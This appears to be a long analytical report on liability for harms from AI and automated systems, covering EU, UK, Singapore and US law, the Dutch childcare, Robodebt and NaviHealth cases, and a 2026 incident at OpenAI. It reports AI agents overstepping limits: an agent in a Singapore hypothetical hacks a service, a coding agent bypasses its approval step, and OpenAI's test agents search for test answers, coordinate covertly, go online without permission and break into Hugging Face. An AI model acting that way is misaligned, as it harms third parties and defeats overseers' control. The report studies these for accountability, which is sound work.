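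If the reviewer were the deployer's employee, the deployer would also owe the reviewer's 20% share, and the victim would recover everything under either several liability or joint and several liability. Several liability therefore also gives deployers an incentive to use contractors as reviewers. Critics of joint and several liability usually object that it can be harsh on a solvent defendant. For example, if the deployer went bankrupt too, the developer would pay $1 million despite bearing only 30% of the fault.

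### European duties and claims

The European Union's AI Act sets out duties that may help a court decide whether a company took reasonable care. It does not itself give an injured person a claim for compensation.

Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The developer can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

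Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think that following the instructions could create a serious risk. Both articles put the duty on organisations rather than on the reviewer. A deployer that blames a reviewer for not stopping a system would have to explain whether the reviewer had the authority to stop it.

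Htin objects that such laws require a human to be present without ensuring that the person is capable of oversight. This objection is unfair to these two articles, which address capability at length. But neither article specifies how many cases a person can check in a day or what share of errors she should catch, so a deployer that sets reviewers an impossible quota could still claim to comply.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments postponed the EU's high-risk AI duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

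Compensation comes from other laws, including the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. A person can claim for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data, but not for a purely financial loss such as a wrongly refused loan.

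Under the directive, if a defect and another person's omission together cause harm, the omission also does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, although the manufacturer may seek a contribution from that person under national law. For example, if a defective program and an inattentive radiologist together injure a patient, the developer owes the patient full compensation. Htin adds that courts must presume a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption.

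The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who had to prove fault, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then acted or failed to act on it. The Commission reasoned that such harm was no harder to trace than harm without AI, which is doubtful when the person could not check the advice she followed. Under this exclusion, a victim might have lost the directive's help if a human reviewer stood between the program and the decision.

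### Immunity in Britain, shares in Colorado

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat, or *user-in-charge*, is not criminally liable for the way the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. The company behind the feature answers to the regulator. The user-in-charge must still stay fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car asks her to take over, her immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out.

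An earlier British law makes the insurer compensate the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so a user's lack of assets does not reduce what the victim receives.

The immunity would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. It applies only if the car can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road in order to intervene immediately, and both of their cars needed such monitoring. Parliament thus excused users from blame only when the system is good enough to drive without a human reviewer. Even then, a user who has to take over at short notice could still have some of the difficulties that Elish described in airline pilots.

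Colorado's 2026 rule uses relative fault, so each party's liability depends on its share of responsibility for the harm. The state's general negligence law has worked in a similar way since 1986. It normally limits each defendant to its own percentage, and a defendant can ask the jury to assign a percentage to someone who hasn't been sued. In the $1 million example, that general law would leave the victim with $800,000. Relative fault can reflect what each party did, which a fixed immunity cannot, but somebody has to determine the percentages, and people in the blame experiments often gave quite different shares to parties who met the same conditions.

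### Singapore's sleeping user

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, convened more than 20 academics, officials and lawyers to consider how private law applies to AI agents. Their discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), examines a case in which the reviewer had no chance to review.

Alice uses an AI agent as a personal assistant and has told it to ask her before sensitive tasks or high-impact actions. She tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight, but the cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into the service, causing further disruption and exposing other customers' data. Some of those customers have their identities stolen. In its written reasoning, the agent had recognised that it should consult Alice but concluded that she was asleep and the class might soon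 be full.

The group first considered what each party controlled. The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts. The company that sold the assistant could have tested for such behaviour and built in a way for users to approve actions. The maker of the browser tool had supplied one that worked as intended. The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and doubted that such a person should have to watch a general-purpose agent constantly.

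A negligence claim would still face several obstacles. The customers whose data leaked had no relationship with the company that sold the assistant, so a court might find that it owed them no duty. Establishing whether the model, the assistant's design or Alice's instructions caused the hack would require expensive technical evidence. The agent's written reasoning seems to show that a better instruction from Alice would have made no difference, but such text may not accurately describe how a model reached its decision.

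An agent's unpredictability is a limited defence, because liability generally depends on whether the defendant could foresee the type of harm, not the exact way it happened. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have expected theft, but it should have expected that a trading agent could lose people money. It is harder to argue that a company should have foreseen identity theft from an agent booking a class. Some members replied that everyone knows agents act in unexpected ways, so companies that release them have accepted the risk.

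The group thought everyone in Alice's case might have taken reasonable care, which would be a legal version of Matthias's responsibility gap. That seems too generous to the company that sold the assistant. Telling an agent to ask first does not prevent it from going ahead, and the group had heard of a real case with the same weakness. A coding agent needed approval from a head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone, and it found a way to release its change without him. Once such cases are known, a company that relies on an approval step the agent can bypass has a weak argument that it took reasonable care.

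Most of the group thought existing law could handle many cases, although claimants would struggle with proof and cost. The members included employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google, which benefit if the law stays as it is, but also academics and lawyers in private practice. The paper makes no specific policy recommendations.

### Moving the loss by contract

Companies can also agree among themselves who will ultimately pay. Dickinson Wright describes a major AI provider whose updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. These terms don't normally prevent a victim from suing the provider, because she hasn't signed them. They mainly affect how the companies divide the cost afterwards.

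If the victim in the $1 million example collects everything from the deployer under joint and several liability, the deployer would ordinarily recover $300,000 from the developer. If the contract rules out that claim, the deployer bears the full $1 million even though it was 50% at fault. If the victim collects from the developer instead, the developer would want an *indemnity*, a promise by the deployer to reimburse it. Whether "solely responsible" amounts to such a promise depends on the rest of the contract and its governing law.

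These terms can shift a loss away from the party who could have prevented it. A small clinic cannot retrain a model or negotiate much with a large provider. IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the user with the whole risk. A general warning that agents may behave unexpectedly does little to help, because the user still doesn't know what to watch for.

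Some laws limit the use of contracts to exclude liability. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act restricts certain disclaimers, and the EU's Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from excluding their liability to an injured person by contract. New York has passed a law on companion chatbots for minors that will void contract terms waiving liability from 1 January 2027, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). None of these laws prevents two large companies from dividing a loss between themselves.

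Contracts can also make review more effective. IMDA imagines a company whose AI agents buy goods and whose staff check the purchases once a week. If the company's contracts let it cancel any purchase within a week, the staff can undo a mistake instead of only reporting the loss.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers intentional access to computers without authorisation and allows civil claims for losses of at least $5,000. If a company's AI agent breaks into a system on its own, the company may not have intended it. Some legal experts told the Los Angeles Times that a criminal investigation of such attacks would therefore face an extremely high burden (*AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, 2026).

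On 1 October 2026, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to change this. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes three main provisions of the AI Agent Accountability Act:

- Operators would come under provisions of the hacking law if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking.
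- Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards.
- The federal and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

An agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense, so the first provision depends on a person's recklessness. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley says users should be liable when they deploy agents recklessly. If "operator" includes an employee who starts or supervises an agent for her employer, the bill could apply to a reviewer as well as the company. The test for developers is easier for prosecutors to meet than intent, because "had reason to know" covers a company that should have discovered the danger but didn't.

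A developer might point to a human reviewer as one of its reasonable safeguards. But Chris Painter, who heads the AI evaluation organisation METR, warned senators that agents often work too fast and in too great a volume for detailed human supervision (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A court would have to ask whether the reviewer could realistically have stopped the hacking.

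The bill had not become law when Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) describes a change in federal AI policy as unlikely without President Trump's signature, and he has repeatedly rejected more regulation. If the bill is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The bill is easy to confuse with Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a separate bill that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes.

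### Where liability should fall

Htin's argument for making developers liable relies on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle of the *cheapest cost avoider*, which places liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That is often the developer, who can improve a warning display for a thousand hospitals, whereas each hospital would have to train its own staff to work around a bad one. Hawley argues more simply that AI systems are products and their makers should pay for the damage the systems do. His earlier AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would have made developers liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care.

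Critics answer that such liability slows useful technology. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that developers and deployers would spend time and money on precautions when those resources could help maintain America's lead in AI. A developer also cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Both points are stronger objections to unlimited liability than to liability for dangers that the developer knew of and could have fixed.

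Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. Developers still have a reason to test their systems, because fewer accidents mean fewer payouts. If a carefully tested system causes two accidents a year and a careless rival's causes ten similar ones, the rival pays five times as much. A government technology executive argued in The Business Times that the incentive to test properly disappears if the payout is the same either way, but this overlooks how often each company would have to pay. The incentive does weaken if a company is too poor to pay, or if victims cannot show which system harmed them.

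Htin prefers a negligence rule. He would presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it showed that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. The victim would then not have to find the fault inside a neural network. But a developer can document every step of a risk process and still release a system that nobody can supervise, so courts should also ask whether the reviewers could do the tasks the documents assigned to them.

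Unlike the developer, a hospital that deploys an AI program knows its patients, sets the quota and can measure how many errors get through. It also benefits from the time the program saves. These are good reasons to let victims claim from the deployer first, particularly since most will know which hospital treated them but not who trained the model. But the deployer needs a real right to recover the developer's share, or contracts like the one Dickinson Wright describes will leave it paying for defects it could not have found.

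The argument for making individuals liable is deterrence. A reviewer who risks nothing may approve results without reading them, and IMDA's group had a similar concern about users who never have to bear a loss. Personal liability makes some sense for a reviewer who deliberately ignored a warning. But it is a poor way to compensate people, since few employees could pay $200,000, and it does not deter a mistake that most careful people would make. It may also distort decisions. Htin describes social workers who are in trouble if they override a program and a tragedy follows, but also if they follow it and it discriminates.

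Insurance could cover a loss that no party can pay. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts at a congressional event discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, based on the American scheme for nuclear accidents. The British motor rules already do something similar on a smaller scale. Either approach lets the victim be paid before anyone decides how much the reviewer was at fault.

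## Why officials and claims staff could not challenge the systems they worked with

Anyone judging a reviewer should ask whether she could have stopped the error. Stopping an error can be hard even for people who see that something is wrong. In three well-documented cases, somebody inside the organisation warned that it was treating people badly, and the organisation carried on.

The Dutch tax authority used machine learning to choose which childcare claims to check, and an American health company used records of past patients to predict how long new ones would need care. Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, did little more than divide people's annual income by 26. Staff struggled to challenge all three systems, so the complexity of AI cannot be the whole explanation.

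### A score without a reason

The Dutch state helps parents pay for childcare. For years its tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud and ordered them to repay the money. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä puts the number of victims in the tens of thousands. One mother, Leysner, thought her tax bill was a mistake, and the dispute lasted nine years.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines the authority's *risk classification model*, which scored how likely each application for the allowance was to be inaccurate. The model was self-learning, meaning it changed its scoring with experience, without a programmer writing the changes. If it flagged a parent as a fraud risk, an official had to review the file by hand.

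That official did not learn why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). She could check the parent's documents, but she couldn't tell whether the model had reacted to a suspicious figure or to the parent's nationality. If she found nothing wrong, she couldn't tell whether the model was mistaken or she had missed something.

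The model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones, and Amnesty describes its learning as a discriminatory loop. Such a loop can arise even if officials judge every file correctly. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents apply, and 10% of each group have made a mistake. The model sends officials 100 Dutch files and 300 foreign ones, chosen no better than at random within each group. The officials find about 10 mistakes by Dutch parents and 30 by foreign parents. If the model learns from the number of mistakes found and ignores the number of files checked, it will treat foreign parents as three times as risky and flag more of them. The officials' correct decisions would then add to the bias, and none of them could have seen it in a single file.

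Parents who asked what they had done wrong got no answer, partly because the officials did not know either, according to *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, from the digital rights network EDRi. It adds that the manual review weakened the parents' legal position. European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about an algorithm's logic, but mainly when the decision is fully automated. Review by an official who could not explain the score was therefore enough to deprive parents of an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held in a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it.

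The risk model was a small but important part of the scandal, according to Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021). The best-known internal warning was about a different part, a fraud investigation in which the tax authority had stopped the allowance of some 300 families who used the same childminding agency. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its senior legal advisers, wrote in a memorandum that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. Managers did not follow her advice, and the public learned of the memorandum only in 2020, when parliament was investigating the scandal.

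Palmen knew exactly what was wrong and said what to do about it, so a better explanation of the model would not have helped her. She needed someone to act on her advice who had the power to pay compensation.

### Debts by division

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and involved no machine learning. Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, used Robodebt to look for people who had reported too little. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system divided a person's annual earnings, taken from tax records, by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, DHS invited the person to prove that the reported figure was right. Anyone who did not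 received a demand for repayment.

Averaging works for someone with a steady wage but not for someone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her annual earnings are $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the system will calculate that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, a debt of $5,850, when she owes nothing.

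DHS had used averaging before Robodebt, but its staff had done more of the checking. The report of the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into Robodebt, describes the earlier process in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Compliance officers contacted recipients, examined their files and used legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the figure or face a debt and possibly a 10% penalty. In effect, DHS had made the recipient the reviewer. She might need payslips from as far back as 2010, but had no power to demand them from a former employer. Air Canada tried a similar argument when it said that Moffatt should have checked its chatbot's answer against another page.

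The scheme's savings depended on removing the compliance officers' work. According to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*, Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager who helped develop the proposal, knew it would be "physically and economically untenable" if staff investigated manually and used averaging only as a last resort. An employee who asked for a proper check of each debt was therefore asking the department to give up the scheme.

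### How the legal doubts disappeared

Averaging also wasn't the method that Australia's social security law required for calculating income, and officials raised this before the scheme began. The table combines dates from the National Anti-Corruption Commission and LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. DSS is the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy.

| Date | What happened |
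|---|---|
| June 2014 | DHS staff describe the scheme in a minute that identifies no legal barrier |
| November 2014 | Lawyers advise DSS that averaging does not accord with the law; the inquiry finds no evidence that DSS told DHS at the time |
| January 2015 | DHS tells its own minister that the scheme may need new legislation |
| February 2015 | Withnell misleads two DSS officials by telling them that the scheme will not involve averaging |
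| March 2015 | A cabinet committee approves a proposal that mentions neither averaging nor the legal problem |
| January 2017 | DHS pauses the scheme after public criticism, and the Ombudsman begins to investigate |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman finds that the scheme complies with the law, and DHS resumes it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging are unlawful |

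The Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, had the best chance of stopping Robodebt early. But Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The Royal Commission found that she did not mention the 2014 legal advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017. DSS later supplied that advice with new advice that reached the opposite conclusion. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was incorrect and that pressure on the lawyer who wrote it had influenced it. DSS also withheld the instructions behind the 2014 advice, which would have shown that the lawyers had been asked about essentially the same scheme.

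Departments could also avoid an unwelcome legal opinion by leaving it as a draft. In 2018 an outside law firm gave DSS draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never had it finalised. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that both departments finalise such drafts within three months or record why they had not.

### Who answered for Robodebt

The Australian government eventually cancelled the debts based on averaging and refunded what people had paid. Holding individuals to account took longer. A taskforce at the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards of conduct, received 16 referrals (the commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*). It found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code of conduct 97 times (The New Daily, *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report*,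 2024). The commission named two of them, the former department heads Kathryn Campbell and Renee Leon.

The penalties available for these breaches were modest. Departments could reprimand, fine or demote current staff, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*, but they could not demote someone who had left. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commissioner could rule on the conduct of former department heads.

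The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet in 2015 and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. In 2025 it decided to investigate after all, and it interviewed or examined more than 40 witnesses. In March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell.

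Withnell and Wilson had both retired. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that the commission referred neither to prosecutors because key admissions they made during the investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial. The powers that helped investigators establish what happened may therefore have made punishment less likely. The commission also stressed that serious maladministration is often not corruption. Clearing Campbell of corruption therefore did not cancel the earlier finding that she had broken the code of conduct.

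### Within 1% of a prediction

The American case involves nursing-home coverage under Medicare Advantage, private insurance for older and disabled Americans that is largely funded by the government. Some Medicare Advantage plans hired NaviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, to manage patients' care after they left hospital. NaviHealth's nH Predict tool estimated how many days a patient would need in a nursing home. Futurism reported that Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, said the tool was "basically learning all the inequalities of our current system", since some past patients had left early only because they could not pay. A tool that learns from past stays is machine learning in a broad sense, even if its statistics are simple.

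Ross and Herman described one denial in a series for the health news site STAT. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, entered a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth to manage nursing-home care. The tool estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes recorded severe pain and she could not dress or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision speculative and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

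In a denial like Walter's, a case manager followed the patient's progress and could argue for a longer stay, but a physician working for the company reviewed the request. When employees argued that patients needed more time, these physicians deferred to the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). In 2021, staff complained in internal company messages that people above them were rejecting attempts to bypass the tool, even for patients who still needed daily infusions to treat infections (STAT, 2023).

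NaviHealth then required its case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days that the tool projected, and later within 1%. Futurism, citing STAT, reports that the 3% target dates from 2022 and the 1% target from 2023, and that the company disciplined or fired people who missed the target. Walter's denial came three years before the first target, so neither target can explain it.

On a single stay of 16.6 days, 3% is 12 hours and 1% is 4 hours, so neither target would allow even one extra day. But Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, which carries STAT's own description of its findings, calls the 1% figure an "overall target", which suggests an average over many patients. That is less absurd but still strict. If a case manager had 50 patients like Walter, the tool would project 830 days in total, and she could add about 25 days under a 3% target or 8 under a 1% target. One patient who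 needed three more weeks would take up most of the 25 days, or more than twice the 8, unless she sent other patients home early.

The evidence for these targets is good but comes from one investigation, by STAT. The journalism association, Futurism and the awards page all rely on it. Patients' families are suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota, and their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that there was a 1% target and that employees who deviated from the tool were dismissed. It also cites STAT's reporting. In February 2025 the judge let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue and dismissed the rest, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

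NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that it did not use the tool to decide coverage, only as a guide to the help a patient might need. UnitedHealth similarly told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. But if case managers could lose their jobs when stays differed by 1% from a prediction, the prediction heavily influenced coverage, even though the written rules may well match what the companies said. UnitedHealth could test its answer by publishing how often staff asked for more days than the tool projected and how often they got them.

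### Why objections went nowhere

The Dutch officials had the clearest problem with hidden reasons, but even a simple rule can be hidden. In Australia, Centrelink's system averaged earnings by division, which anyone could check if they knew the system was doing it. A manager named Harfield told a superior by email that Centrelink had not changed how it assessed earnings and used averaging only as a last resort. She later agreed before the Royal Commission that this was wrong and said others had described the scheme to her that way, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt inquiry probes department role* (2022). Baker, who had worked for Centrelink, testified that staff had no training in reviewing the averaging system's decisions, as The QLDR's *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* reports.

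Staff may also be unable to challenge a system when they can see it is wrong without knowing its reasons. NaviHealth's case managers did not need to know how nH Predict worked to see that a patient on daily infusions was too ill to go home. But they could lose their jobs for disagreeing with the tool and faced no penalty for agreeing, even when it was wrong and the patient suffered the consequences. Amber Lynch, a case manager whom NaviHealth fired, said she came to see herself as "just a moneymaker for this company". She has reason to resent her former employer, but her account fits the reported target.

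Centrelink staff described a similar imbalance, though it involved no numerical target. According to Riotact (2023), one former employee wrote that managers threatened and intimidated staff who wanted to escalate their concerns about averaging, and told them to "shut up and just do our job". If objections are risky and rarely succeed, even conscientious people will stop making them. Managers may then take the silence as a sign that the system works.

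Objections also tended to reach people who needed the system to succeed. Baker said that whenever Centrelink staff raised concerns, they were told the system was "working as intended". It did divide by 26 as designed, but the staff were objecting to the design. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Malisa Golightly, a senior DHS official, put unreasonable pressure on her staff to deliver the scheme on time and within its predicted cost, despite concerns that warranted independent legal advice. At NaviHealth, the physicians who reviewed requests for longer stays worked for the company that set the target. Palmen's memorandum criticising the authority's conduct went to the authority's own managers. A protected channel for objections would have helped these officials and staff only if it reached someone outside the line of command who could change the decision.

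In Robodebt, each office also relied on another to have checked the law. Morrison's portfolio put forward 51 proposals for the 2015 budget, and the cabinet committee mostly worked from the finance department's summaries. The head of DSS had signed the Robodebt proposal, which told ministers that the scheme needed no new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered what would have happened if Morrison had asked why DSS had dropped its earlier legal concern. The head of DSS would presumably have asked Wilson, who would presumably have asked Kimber. Kimber had first thought that the scheme needed new legislation but had changed his mind that March. The answer would have reached Morrison with more senior officials' names on it, but nobody would have checked the law again.

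Suppose each of four people misses 40% of errors, like the reviewer in the invented office. If they check independently, an error will get past all of them only 2.6% of the time (0.4 to the fourth power). If three of them trust the fourth instead of checking, it will get past them all 40% of the time, though the organisation chart and the four signatures will look the same.

This mechanism explains less than it seems to, because Withnell and Wilson deliberately misled people who relied on them. The evidence from the other two cases is thin. Security Health Plan may have assumed that NaviHealth's physicians had checked Walter's condition properly, but it declined to answer questions about her case.

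### Authority that people did not use

A simpler explanation, that people could have stopped these systems and chose not to, fits many of the senior officials. DHS paused Robodebt in January 2017 and later resumed it, so its leaders had the power to halt the scheme. Morrison had signed an earlier briefing that mentioned legal concerns, although he told the Royal Commission that staff had left those concerns out of the final proposal. *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) places major responsibility on the heads of legal divisions who did not pass on their staff's doubts, and on senior leaders who did not pursue the question.

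Wilson is the clearest example of an official who could have challenged the system. She was senior and understood that DHS had not kept its assurances about averaging, and an investigator was asking her about the scheme. She meets the conditions for blame far more fully than a Centrelink employee does. The managers who had Palmen's memorandum could also have acted on it. NaviHealth's physicians had formal authority to approve longer stays, but the reported targets applied to case managers, and it is not clear what happened to a physician who overruled the tool.

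Other officials had the authority to stop a scheme but did not believe they needed to. According to Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Jason Ryman, a DHS director, shared a colleague's worry in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with lawyers or policy staff, but he felt under time pressure to push it forward. The National Anti-Corruption Commission nonetheless accepted that he honestly believed the scheme did not need new legislation, because DHS had long used averaging as a last resort. That belief weakens the charge that he knowingly let an unlawful scheme proceed, but it doesn't excuse his failure to have the proposal checked, since he knew nobody had done so.

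Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement of a class action over Robodebt in 2021, drew the same distinction. He wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was an unreliable basis for debts, but that proving they knew it was unlawful was a different matter. He thought one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. The later corruption findings show that parts of Robodebt were worse than a stuff-up, but only two of the six people referred were found to have acted corruptly.

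The explanation that people had real authority and failed to use it fits front-line staff much less well. Staff with that authority would not have needed to ask supervisors for help, and those who asked would sometimes have got results. Instead, Centrelink staff who complained were told that the scheme was lawful, and when NaviHealth staff tried to bypass the tool, others reversed their decisions. Staff could resign, and one former Centrelink employee wrote that she left because of Robodebt, but resigning did not stop the debts.

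These accounts are open to bias, because after a scandal people have every reason to remember that they objected, and staff who approved everything without a second thought seldom contact journalists or write to an inquiry. Senior people also have a motive to remember events in their own favour. AAP's *Grossly disappointing* reports that in 2026 Morrison again said his department's advice had been wrong and that he had relied on it. Messages written at the time are better evidence than later recollections from either group. STAT obtained internal NaviHealth messages in which employees complained in 2021, well before a scandal gave them a reason to distance themselves.

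## Who knew and who could act before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see how much they could do. Nobody told them to attack another company. Some of them searched the internet for the test's answers, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

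People inside OpenAI had noticed something wrong well before the worst harm, as had people at Centrelink and NaviHealth. OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agents, and the reviewers were its own staff, so nobody had to go outside the company to warn someone who could stop the tests.

### Six weeks of warnings

Most of what outsiders know about the staff's decisions comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The table is based on that report.

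| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | Who could act | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | Not stated | Not stated |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert about network scanning to agents in a hacking test that were using a message board | On-call staff gave advice; the report does not identify who decided | Let the test continue |
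| 5–6 July | Responders to an outage found unauthorised administrator-level access to an internal service | Leaders of incident response | Took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Those leaders still did not know about the message board | Not stated | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Not applicable | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
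| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected | Incident responders | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The May observation is the most puzzling. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately and offline, but a team saw them working together and online. The company has not said whether that team told anyone or had the power to stop the training. Metz and Stone wrote for Bloomberg that OpenAI "knew" in late May. That is a fair description of the company, which is responsible for passing on what its staff learn, but the people who made the later decisions may have heard nothing about it.

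OpenAI missed other signs. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found that its agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and apparently tested the site for weaknesses as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He thinks that catching this in May could have prevented the July attack. In that case OpenAI would have failed to detect the activity, whereas in June its staff detected activity and let it continue.

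On 27 June the on-call staff knew about the alert and had some influence over the response, but they advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required". An alert about hacking is easy to explain away during a hacking test, but this one concerned OpenAI's own research network. It is hard to judge how careless the advice was without knowing how many such alerts the staff handled in a normal week, what instructions they had, and whether they had heard about the May observation.

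OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the message board existed or see why the agents' messages mattered. This gap may have been negligent, because on-call staff had found the board eight days earlier, and either nobody told the leaders or nobody asked. The leaders evidently understood that agents were part of the problem, because the repairs restricted what agents could do on the service. By 8 July, the day after the restart, agents were online again and had built a new board.

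Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, told a conference in August that OpenAI's staff did not realise the agents had broken out again until Hugging Face disclosed the attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Even then, they did not immediately connect the attack to their agents. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the break-in to its own systems.

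Shutting down the models took longer still. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July and found another copy running on 29 July.

### Warnings to executives

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), published in the New York Times on 29 September, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

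The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, so that part does not depend on memory. It is less clear whether they also saw the executives' reply or only heard about it. The claim that nothing changed rests on the word of the two employees, whom the paper does not name because they had no permission to speak. The article does not date the emails, so they may have been sent before or after the May observation.

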